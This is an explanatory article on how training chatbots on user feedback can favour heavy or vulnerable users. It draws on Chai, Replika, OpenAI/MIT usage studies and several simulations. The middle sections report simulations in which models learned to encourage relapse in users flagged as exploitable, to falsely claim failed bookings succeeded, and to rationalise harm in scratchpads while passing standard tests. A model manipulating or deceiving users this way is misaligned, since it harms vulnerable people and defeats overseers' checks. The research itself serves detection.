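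The study also did not measure loneliness, dependence or well-being. It treated a longer conversation as a sign of enjoyment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues conjectured, without testing the idea, that this kind of training could have contributed to a Chai chatbot's harmful messages to a man who died by suicide.

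### Replika's alternative: asking users how they feel

Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, professed a different goal. Eugenia Kuyda, its founder and chief executive, said in an interview for Conceivable with Noor's *The multi-million dollar business of AI friendship* (2024) that Replika optimized its models for, and mostly judged them by, the share of conversations that users said had made them feel better. For its baseline model, that share was almost 90 percent.

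Replika says on its blog that it also uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single messages to fine-tune its language model. It says the app also asks users during a session how the conversation makes them feel, with happy, neutral and sad as the possible answers. On a help page, Replika encourages people to rate messages regularly to improve "your AI's conversations". Users might conclude that they are teaching only their own companion, but their votes also help train a model that others use.

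Asking people how they feel measures benefit more directly than counting their messages does, because someone who keeps chatting out of distress can say so. But when the result is reported as a share of conversations, people who have more conversations still count more, and those who felt worse and deleted the app no longer answer. Someone can also feel better after every conversation and still become dependent on having them.

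In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO*, recorded about a year after Chai's paper, Kuyda argued that the data flywheel, the kind of cycle Chai had planned, no longer made sense. She said any new chatbot could quickly collect enough data, and quality now mattered more than volume. Under that approach, heavy users gain less influence from the volume of their feedback, and more depends on whose feedback the company selects as good.

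Emotionally invested users also influenced Replika without rating anything. Kuyda told Conceivable with Noor that some users hated the change when the company tried to move people to much smarter models. Many longtime users still preferred the original, very limited model, and Replika kept it available. Kuyda also said the company sometimes had to "throttle" how much Replika appeared to know, because people do not want a know-it-all partner. A user who shares a video would rather have a companion that is delighted by it than one that has already seen it and can suggest ten more.

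## Simulated training on a small group of exploitable users, 2024

Heavy users of a companion app can influence training by supplying more data than everyone else. In a 2024 simulation with language models playing the users, Williams and colleagues showed that a small group can shape a chatbot without supplying extra data, as long as the model can distinguish the group's members from other users. They call exploitable users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies can win their approval.

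Exploitable users and emotionally invested users are different groups, since a person can depend on a chatbot for comfort and still prefer honest advice. The simulation's exploitable users were designed both to rely too heavily on the chatbot and to approve when it encouraged something harmful.

### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta. It had already had safety training and behaved almost harmlessly at first. Williams and colleagues trained it with a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single replies labelled good or bad. This suits thumbs ratings, because a user who presses a thumb has usually seen only one reply. Each round had four steps:

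1. The chatbot held thousands of conversations with simulated users. Each started from a different situation, written in advance by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
2. A language model that knew what the user wanted rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The score was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave to each.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training ignored the rest.
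4. KTO made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. The updated chatbot then started the next round.

The experiment covered four settings with about 128,000 opening situations in all.

| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
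| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | Not mentioning an error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a first step | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user asks about a contested issue | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree even with extreme views |

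In the first experiments every user was exploitable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It arose from chance variation alone. Some replies were slightly more indulgent than others and these scored higher, so the next round started from a slightly more indulgent model.

### Two kinds of therapy user

Probably not everyone who seeks help for an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups, exploitable users and others. Every conversation opened with notes that the chatbot supposedly remembered about the user, including age, job, history and character traits. The traits suggested that exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others could make their own decisions.

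The groups also rated replies differently. In conversations about overspending, the rating model was instructed that exploitable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and that all other users wanted it to advise against overspending. The chatbot was not told about this difference and had to learn from the ratings which traits went with which preference.

The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in exploitable users even when they made up only 2 percent of all users, and it answered everyone else appropriately. In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues report that the amount of harm to exploitable users barely depended on their number, and that they saw little sign of the effect weakening at the smallest share they tried.

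A model trained on simulated users, 10 percent of whom were exploitable, gave opposite advice in response to the same message when only one description of the user in the notes changed. In the message, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days writes that he is exhausted, afraid of losing his job and tempted to use again. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to go ahead. When they instead described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it urged him not to relapse and suggested exercise or meditation.

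### Why 2 percent is enough

Let e be the exploitable fraction of users. If the model can recognise them, its average reward is

e × (reward from exploitable users) + (1 − e) × (reward from everyone else).

The replies to one group do not affect the other group's ratings, so training can raise both at once. When exploitable users are a small share of all users, they contribute less to the overall rating, but the replies that maximise their contribution stay the same. If harmful validation earns higher ratings from these users than any safe reply does, then it maximises their ratings whether they make up 2 percent of users or 50 percent.

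The majority can outvote so small a group only when the model must treat all users alike. In that case, a heavy user's extra ratings add to their influence. In the simulation, the model could treat exploitable users differently, so their ratings did not have to compete with the majority's. These users rated no more often than anyone else, so giving every user equal weight would not have removed the incentive to exploit them.

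Most real cases lie between perfect recognition and none. Suppose that, given what it has read so far, the model's best estimate of the probability that a user is exploitable is q. If validation gains a points with an exploitable user and loses b points with anyone else, it pays when

q × a > (1 − q) × b.

When a and b are equal, q has to exceed one half. How much evidence that takes depends on how common exploitable users are. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a user is exploitable are

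e / (1 − e) × L,

where L is how many times more common the clue is among exploitable users than among others. With half the population exploitable, any clue with L above 1 is enough. At 2 percent, L must be above 49. A trait such as overdependence on the chatbot passes that test easily if it appears in almost no one else's notes, while a slightly needy tone would not.

The size of the group still affects how fast a model learns. Williams and colleagues argue in their post that the absolute number of examples matters more than the fraction, just as a language model can discuss Paris although only a tiny part of its training text is about Paris. Suppose a model needs 10,000 ratings from exploitable users. If those users are 2 percent of the population, chat as much as others and rate one reply in a thousand, the service must produce 500 million replies to collect enough ratings. An app of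 Chai's size would take about a week to produce that many. It would take less time if the exploitable users chatted more than others.

Keeping only the best- and worst-rated conversations may also have given exploitable users more than 2 percent of the training examples. An exploitable user who received a cautious reply early on would tend to rate it very low, putting the conversation among the thumbs-down examples. Real ratings may be skewed similarly, since people with strong reactions are more likely to rate a reply.

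A model is less able to target paid annotators in this way. It usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person giving the feedback.

### Recognising users without being told

The word "gullible" in the notes might have made the task too easy. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues replaced it with other clues.

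| How the groups differed | Result |
|---|---|
| No notes, but a first message that made the user's wishes fairly clear | The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes |
| No notes, and first messages that were hard to tell apart | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
| Identical openings, so that only the later conversation differed | 75% of conversations with exploitable users were harmful, and 20% of those with others |
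| Notes in which exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue | It learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the trait of gullibility |

The colour test shows that the model needed no concept of vulnerability, since any feature that correlated with the right ratings was enough. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" slowed learning because it made the safety-trained model respond more cautiously.

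Williams and colleagues ran these variants with half the users exploitable, a mix in which weak clues are enough. This matters most for the test with identical openings. If its error rates held in a population with 2 percent exploitable users, 93 percent of the harmful conversations would be with other people, who would rate them badly. Training would then push the model to wait for stronger evidence or to give up the behaviour. The researchers also expect the error rates to change with the mix. The appendix therefore shows that a model can pick up faint clues, and the main experiment shows that it can target a very small group, but neither shows a model doing both at once.

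Real conversations probably contain more evidence about a user than two messages do. Williams and colleagues used the notes partly to represent what a chatbot could learn about someone over a very long conversation. Emotionally invested users tell a chatbot a lot about themselves, so they may be easier to recognise than people who ask it for recipes.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. They drew on two public datasets of compared replies, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, using the preferred replies as positive examples and the rejected ones as negative examples. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when the safety data made up 75 percent of the training data. A likely reason is that the two kinds of data barely conflict, since a model can refuse dangerous requests from strangers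 and still encourage a user whose notes mention dependence on the chatbot.

They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. One version used a short instruction, another a long list of principles, and a third a five-point scale of harm with a strict cut-off. A further version used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably across the four settings.

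In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful, and the filter eventually rejected nearly all of the model's conversations. Williams and colleagues think the model learned from the examples that passed the filter, in which mildly indulgent replies scored higher than stricter ones, and extended the trend to replies far more indulgent than any it had trained on. If they are right, a developer who deletes every dangerous reply can still end up with a harmful model when users consistently give higher ratings to the more indulgent of two acceptable replies.

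In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from booking at all. It told one user who wanted film festival tickets that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll compared the process to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each bad behaviour is removed. A listener asked whether a developer could train a model to spot exploitable users and exclude their feedback. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, since the chatbot sometimes identified the relevant traits in its written reasoning, but had not worked it out.

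### Why average test scores missed the change

Developers commonly check a new model with standard sets of questions. Williams and colleagues used three such sets, two for sycophancy (whether a model changes its answers or praise to suit the user) and one for toxic language. The trained model scored slightly worse than the original when every therapy user was exploitable, but the difference disappeared when 2 percent were.

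The test questions contained nothing to suggest an exploitable user, so the model answered them as it would answer other users. Safety data made the scores even more misleading because it improved them, in some cases beyond the original model's, while the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations continued.

Testing on real conversations would help, but an average would still hide the problem. If a model harms every exploitable user and no one else, and 2 percent of users are exploitable, its overall rate of harm is 2 percent. A reviewer would have to read conversations from 149 randomly chosen users for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one exploitable user. If one user in a thousand were exploitable, the reviewer would need about 3,000. A reviewer who knew which traits mattered could find the problem with a few test prompts, but the developer may not know them, especially if they are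 as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

A reader of the post asked whether the standard tests would reveal the harm if each question came with notes about an exploitable user. Williams and colleagues guessed that scores for sycophancy and toxicity would then be much worse. They also thought a company could afford to run such tests regularly on the stored memories of all its users, which would catch some but probably not all of the harmful behaviour. Only the company could do this, because outside testers have no access to those memories.

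The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. Williams and colleagues asked the model trained with 10 percent exploitable users to explain its goals in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It occasionally wrote that it was taking advantage of a user's dependence, but far more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, the notes included a statement that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. Training had never rewarded the scratchpad, so this distortion was a side effect of rewarding the replies. Written reasoning does not always match how a model reaches its answer, so these passages are weak evidence about what the model was "trying" to do, but a reviewer who trusted them would have been misled.

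### How much simulated users can establish

The study can be criticised for using no ratings from real people. Williams and colleagues built simulated users who reward harmful validation, so it is unsurprising that the reward favoured it. They concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky decisions that always turn out well. They did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Their main answer to the criticism is that the finding requires only a few people who give this kind of feedback, and it is plausible that such people exist.

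This result answers the objection that most users are sensible. It is weaker evidence about whether real exploitable users leave clear enough clues to be identified, or whether they reward harm as consistently as a language model following an instruction. A real person who gambles may welcome encouragement one day and resent it a few days later. The simulated users also rated every conversation, while most real users never rate any.

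Companies also rarely train on user ratings alone, as Meta's work with hearts illustrates. In the simulation, the reward was just the user's rating minus a small penalty for length. A strong safety score might have outweighed the gain from encouraging drug use, which is easy to recognise as harmful. It would probably do less to prevent replies that flatter users or gently discourage them from seeing friends, because each reply looks innocent on its own.

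Williams and colleagues cited outside support from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues. It asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes and concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had made the model better at persuading them of wrong answers. That support weakened when *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Carroll, found serious faults in the training code. In a reading task, the code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the story. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly under those conditions, though it could still learn to sound correct. After repairs,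 which included switching to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent.

The critics reran only one of the experiments and did not repeat the trials with people. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in real products. Their criticism removes a piece of supporting evidence but does not apply to the simulation itself. It carries extra weight because Carroll co-led the 2024 study with Marcus Williams.

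The results may also depend on the size and age of the models. Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour again increased significantly. They tested the four settings in general, however, and did not establish that the larger models would target a 2 percent minority. They expected better training methods to find harmful strategies more easily, but could not test this over long relationships. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was too unstable to increase the harm much beyond what one or two exchanges produced.

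### Larger models and a different training method

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. The paper measured how much more each model exploited those users than the rest, and compared this gap with model size.

In the therapy setting, larger models exploited users less. The rank correlation between size and the gap was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger models exploited users more in the other two settings, with correlations of 0.81 for advice on a first step and 0.72 for politics. Whether the 2024 result would weaken or grow with larger models therefore depends on the setting, at least up to 14 billion parameters. The models were no newer than those of 2024, so the experiment provides little evidence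 about the systems of 2026.

The reversal seems to come from how the two settings described the chatbot and the user. In the therapy setting, the instructions described the chatbot as a therapist and the notes stated that the user was vulnerable. In the advice setting, the chatbot was a general assistant and the only clue was how eagerly the user sought approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues made the advice chatbot a therapist, larger models were no longer more exploitative. When they also stated the vulnerability in the notes and removed the difference in writing style, the results came close to those for therapy. Larger models seem to take care when explicitly warned that a user is vulnerable, but to exploit the user when there is only a subtle hint. This difference may also explain why the 2024 model learned faster from favourite colours than from the word "gullible". A real chatbot would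 more often have to rely on hints.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that larger models could earn high ratings in therapy conversations by safer means, and that asking the user questions raised the score. This qualifies the claim by Williams and colleagues that a model could maximise its reward only by exploiting the vulnerable group. When a warm and attentive reply pleases a dependent user as much as a harmful one, training does little to favour the harmful reply.

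Part of the difference may come from the training method. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which has the model write several replies to the same message, in this case five, and reinforces those that score better than the others. If all five are safe, training cannot reinforce a harmful one. The 2024 method compared conversations across a whole batch and kept only the extremes, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if its rating was high enough. Safety training seems to protect models by making harmful replies rare. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training became as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models.

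A model's behaviour before training did not predict how exploitative it would become. Three models in one family started with no gap, yet one ended up more exploitative than two smaller models. Among the safety tests, a sycophancy score predicted exploitation well in the advice setting (−0.87) but not in therapy (0.31, not statistically significant).

### When the model cannot see what users want

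*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that an assistant retrained on its own conversations became significantly less honest when only 10 percent of the simulated users were biased. This was an overall loss of honesty, whereas Williams and colleagues had found damage confined to a few people. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compare the two outcomes most directly in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*.

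Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be empathetic. The reward was a simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. Some simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these validation seekers from 0 to 50 percent. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

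When the model could not see users' goals, it became more likely to side with all of them. Before training, it endorsed 34 percent of the posters whom readers had found at fault. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in validation seekers' share of training users, and stayed about the same when there were none. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the increase, which was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who did not.

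Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had lost the ability to tell who was at fault or had merely become more generous. Let H be the share of blameless posters it endorses and F the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and let z convert a share into a position on a bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model separates the two groups, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

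measures how reluctant it is to endorse anyone. The original model endorsed 61 percent of blameless posters and 34 percent of at-fault posters, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. Going from no validation seekers to 50 percent lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes correspond to endorsing roughly 79 percent of blameless posters and 49 percent of at-fault posters. The model could still tell the groups apart but set a lower bar for both.

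When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model instead behaved much like the one in the 2024 study. It endorsed validation seekers at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model had. About a quarter of these users were validation seekers, so this version did not test a minority as small as 2 percent.

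A group's feedback share therefore matters most when the model cannot identify the group. If the trend with hidden goals holds at low shares, a 2 percent share of validation seekers would raise endorsement of at-fault posters by less than one percentage point. In the therapy simulation, where traits were visible, a 2 percent share of exploitable users was enough to produce nearly the full effect on those users. Heavy use by a dependent minority would mainly worsen the general lowering of standards.

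Standard tests also failed to detect the general shift. The trained Qwen models' scores on a common sycophancy test stayed within about 4 points of the original scores, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. Zhang and colleagues detected the change by scoring at-fault and blameless posters separately. They also compared six publicly released empathetic models with the models they were built from, and five were more likely to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. Those models also differ in training data and method, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

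## Measurements of heavy and emotional use, 2025 to 2026

The simulations show what training on a dependent minority of users could do, but their designers chose the size of that minority. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies in which researchers looked for dependent users among real people. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users by then, and OpenAI had never before studied their emotional attachment to it, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

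### Emotional conversations among heavy users of ChatGPT

One of the two studies examined ordinary use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 automated classifiers to analyse more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Each classifier uses a language model to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. Five classifiers look for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 look for specific signs, such as affection or requests for support, and run only if a related broad theme is present.

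OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, refers to nearly 40 million "interactions". These seem to be classifications. The paper reports about 36 million of them, or roughly 12 per conversation.

Phang and colleagues compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to ChatGPT aloud, with a random sample of its users. People joined the heavy group if they were among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages on any given day, and they stayed in it for the rest of the study. The researchers expected speech to encourage emotional use, and in a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected signs of it 3 to 10 times as often in voice as in text. The comparison therefore provides little information about people who only type.

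Heavy users' conversations contained more emotional signs than the control group's on every classifier, and more than twice as many on some. But a few people accounted for much of this. Among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English, the majority showed a typical sign in less than 1 percent of their conversations or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

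The classifiers did not detect emotional investment in most heavy voice users. Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of people account for a disproportionate share of affective use, but they do not say how large that share is. They ranked users separately for each sign of affective use, so the top tenth for pet names may include different people from the top tenth for loneliness.

The team followed the heavy users for up to three months to see whether their conversations became more emotional. About half had at least 14 days of use, and for each of them the team fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained each sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, but a small group's sloped upward. The data can't show whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the increase.

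The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a short survey, 2,333 from the control group and 1,743 from heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. In both groups, only a minority considered it a friend. Phang and colleagues warn of selection bias because people chose whether to reply. Feedback buttons have the same weakness, since the people who respond may differ from those who don't. The survey also appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

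About 400 people both answered the survey and had enough conversations in English to analyse. The conversations of those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more signs of emotion, which suggests that the classifiers detect real emotional engagement.

### More time, more dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the other study, a trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They paid $100 to those who finished, but only 981 did. They randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three tasks (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

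Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, while the heaviest user averaged 27.7. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and socialising less than others who had started at the same level. Emotional dependence here means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time, the top tenths showed statistically significant increases in dependence and decreases in socialising.

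These effects were modest. The average score for dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people had little dependence early on. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that change. The trial may also have missed the people of most interest, because even its heaviest user spent less than half an hour a day with the chatbot, while some conversations on Chai ran to thousands of messages.

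The trial doesn't show that heavy use caused dependence, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Participants decided how long to continue after five minutes, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). A break-up during the month could make someone talk to the chatbot more and see fewer friends. Causes can also run both ways. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

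The trial also lacked a comparison group that used no chatbot. Participants as a whole became less lonely and less sociable over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain this.

The random assignment allows a rough test of whether time itself does harm. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40 percent more than the 4.3 minutes for people with text, and the chatbot's design caused this difference. If time alone produced dependence, the voice group should have become more dependent. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab report that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice. The test is weak, however, because the groups differed by less than two minutes a day and speaking aloud may have benefits that offset the extra time.

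At a given amount of use, people assigned personal topics became lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Among those who used the chatbot longest, being assigned impersonal topics was associated with greater dependence than choosing freely. Counting emotional conversations may therefore miss people who depend on a chatbot but use it for impersonal topics such as history or household budgets.

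In the trial, the classifiers marked a conversation as emotional if any message in it triggered them, which can make long conversations look more emotional than short ones with similar content. With an error rate of 1 percent per message, they would wrongly mark 5 percent of conversations with five messages and 39 percent of those with 50. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and adjust for it in an appendix.

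### How common emotional use is

Estimates of emotional use range from a few hundredths of a percent to a third, largely because they count different things. The lowest come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). In a given week, about 0.15 percent of active users and 0.03 percent of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI was looking for worrying cases, such as attachment that comes at the expense of relationships or obligations, so there are probably more emotionally invested users than these figures show.

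Of the 400 million weekly users reported earlier that year, 0.15 percent would be 600,000 people. But the estimate is sensitive to false positives, and OpenAI says it has to accept some in order to detect a useful fraction of real cases. If a detector wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unaffected users, those errors alone would account for 0.10 percentage points, two thirds of the total.

The share of messages is also a poor measure of how much these users chat, because it includes only messages that show signs of attachment. If the flagged users sent as many messages per person as everyone else, they would account for 0.15 percent of all messages, and about one in five of their messages would show such signs. If they sent ten times as many, they would account for about 1.5 percent of all messages, and about one in 50 of theirs would show such signs. OpenAI's figures are consistent with either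 case.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude were affective. Most of these were about interpersonal advice or coaching, while companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations. Anthropic excluded roleplay with fewer than four user messages and requests to write stories or other content. It also trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay, so an app designed for companionship would have a very different mix.

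If affective conversations are longer than others, they make up a larger share of messages than of conversations. If they ran five times as long, for example, 2.9 percent of conversations would contain 13 percent of messages. The share of messages matters more to a developer who treats every continued conversation as approval, as Chai did.

Anthropic's data can't show whether a few people held most of the affective conversations. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, and concludes that heavy users did not drive the results. But the researchers sampled conversations at random, which captures few from any one person. If they had sampled one conversation in 100, the sample would average 1.15 per user even if every affective user had held 30 such conversations in the two weeks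 studied. The appendix cautions that the low average does not rule out heavy users.

A later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations found that about 6 percent sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That category included careers and money, so the figure does not mean that emotional use had doubled. Relationships made up 12 percent of the requests, or about 0.7 percent of all conversations. Like the OpenAI study of ChatGPT use that Chatterji and colleagues wrote, the analysis counted conversations, not people.

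Surveys give much higher numbers. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third said they had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent said they had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell which led to the other.

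That third may include people who tried a companion app once as well as people who talk to one every night. Many of the young people surveyed were light users. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, nearly half had used AI only a few times or not at all in the past month. In most countries, people with AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as medium quality than as high or low.

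| Source | What the percentage is a share of | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Messages to ChatGPT | Possible heightened attachment | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | Users of ChatGPT active in a week | Possible heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | Companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | Any affective purpose | 2.9% |
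| University of Michigan | Conversations with Claude | Personal advice, including careers and money | About 6% |
| Gault | Survey respondents aged 15 to 22 | Use of any AI as a companion | 33% |

Estimates of influence depend heavily on which figure is used for the group's share of users. Under the formula for feedback share, if 0.15 percent of users each gave 30 times as many ratings as other users, they would supply 4 percent of all ratings. To supply half, they would each have to give about 670 times as many. If emotionally invested users made up 3 percent of a service's users, they would each have to give about 32 times as many to supply half. On a general chatbot, the most worrying cases are therefore unlikely to dominate a pooled signal by numbers alone, though they could still affect a model that distinguishes them from other users.

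### Heavy use is often work

Many of the people who use chatbots most use them for work. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot linked to a search engine, over six months of 2024. They sampled about 250 people for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, so that rare heavy users would be well represented. They compared people active on at least 26 days with those active on ten or fewer.

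| Topic | Share of conversations, least active users | Share of conversations, most active users |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing and editing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% |

If developers overrepresented these heavy users in training, the model would presumably become better at code and documents before it became more affectionate. The differences are small, though, and users needed only 26 active days in six months, about one a week, to count in the most active group. Averages for such a broad group could easily hide a few people who talk to the chatbot for company. A search assistant also probably attracts fewer of those people than ChatGPT's voice mode.

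Among participants in the MIT trial who could choose their own topics, Phang and colleagues found that casual conversation took up a larger share of the heaviest users' chats. Unlike Copilot's users, who came when they had something to ask, these participants had to talk for five minutes every day, which may have left them with little to do but chat.

Heavy users of Copilot differed from other users from their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little over time. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the differences are more inherent than learned. A company therefore can't assume that its heavy users want what newcomers will want with more experience.

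The study also found that WildChat, the public collection of chats from which Shi and colleagues extracted users' feedback, was closer in topic to the conversations of Copilot's most active users than to those of its least active users. On a measure of topic difference, where zero means identical, WildChat scored 0.19 against the most active group and 0.28 against the least active. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute this partly to WildChat's host site, which attracts technically skilled people. This is rare evidence that a dataset used to train on feedback leans toward heavy users, and those users resemble programmers and writers more than people seeking company.

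The two companies' findings are compatible because time spent with a chatbot can partly predict emotional use even if most heavy users are working. A developer who capped how much feedback counted from each user would therefore also reduce the influence of people who use the chatbot heavily for work.

### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Counting emotionally invested users also requires a definition, and researchers disagree about which terms to use. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies did not show attachment in the psychological sense or a distinct addiction.

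In attachment theory, a bond with someone means wanting to stay close to them, turning to them in distress, using them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and being upset by separation. Liking a chatbot or using it every day does not meet that standard. Relying on a chatbot is also not enough to count as addiction, which requires losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite serious harm. A person who asks a chatbot for reassurance each night may do none of these.

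The review is small and does not claim to cover every study. Its selection of studies had to be reconstructed because the original search records had not survived. It mainly addresses what researchers have measured, so it does not rule out that some users are addicted.

Other researchers do use the word "addiction", including Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), who distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes" in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. The University of British Columbia's account of the research, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), reports that some people have developed addictive patterns that affect their daily lives, and that the design of chatbots may be partly to blame. Only pseudosocial companionship is mainly about company, so even a sound measure of addiction would include people who are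 not emotionally invested in a relationship with the chatbot.

Questionnaires can blur the same distinction. Some scales of "AI dependence" adapt the symptoms of behavioural addiction, such as craving and withdrawal. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that these scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who can't meet deadlines without a chatbot could score high without feeling any affection for it. Definitions also overlap. One study covered by another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, defines addiction to generative AI partly as excessive attachment, a concept that Impram and Szabo want to keep separate.

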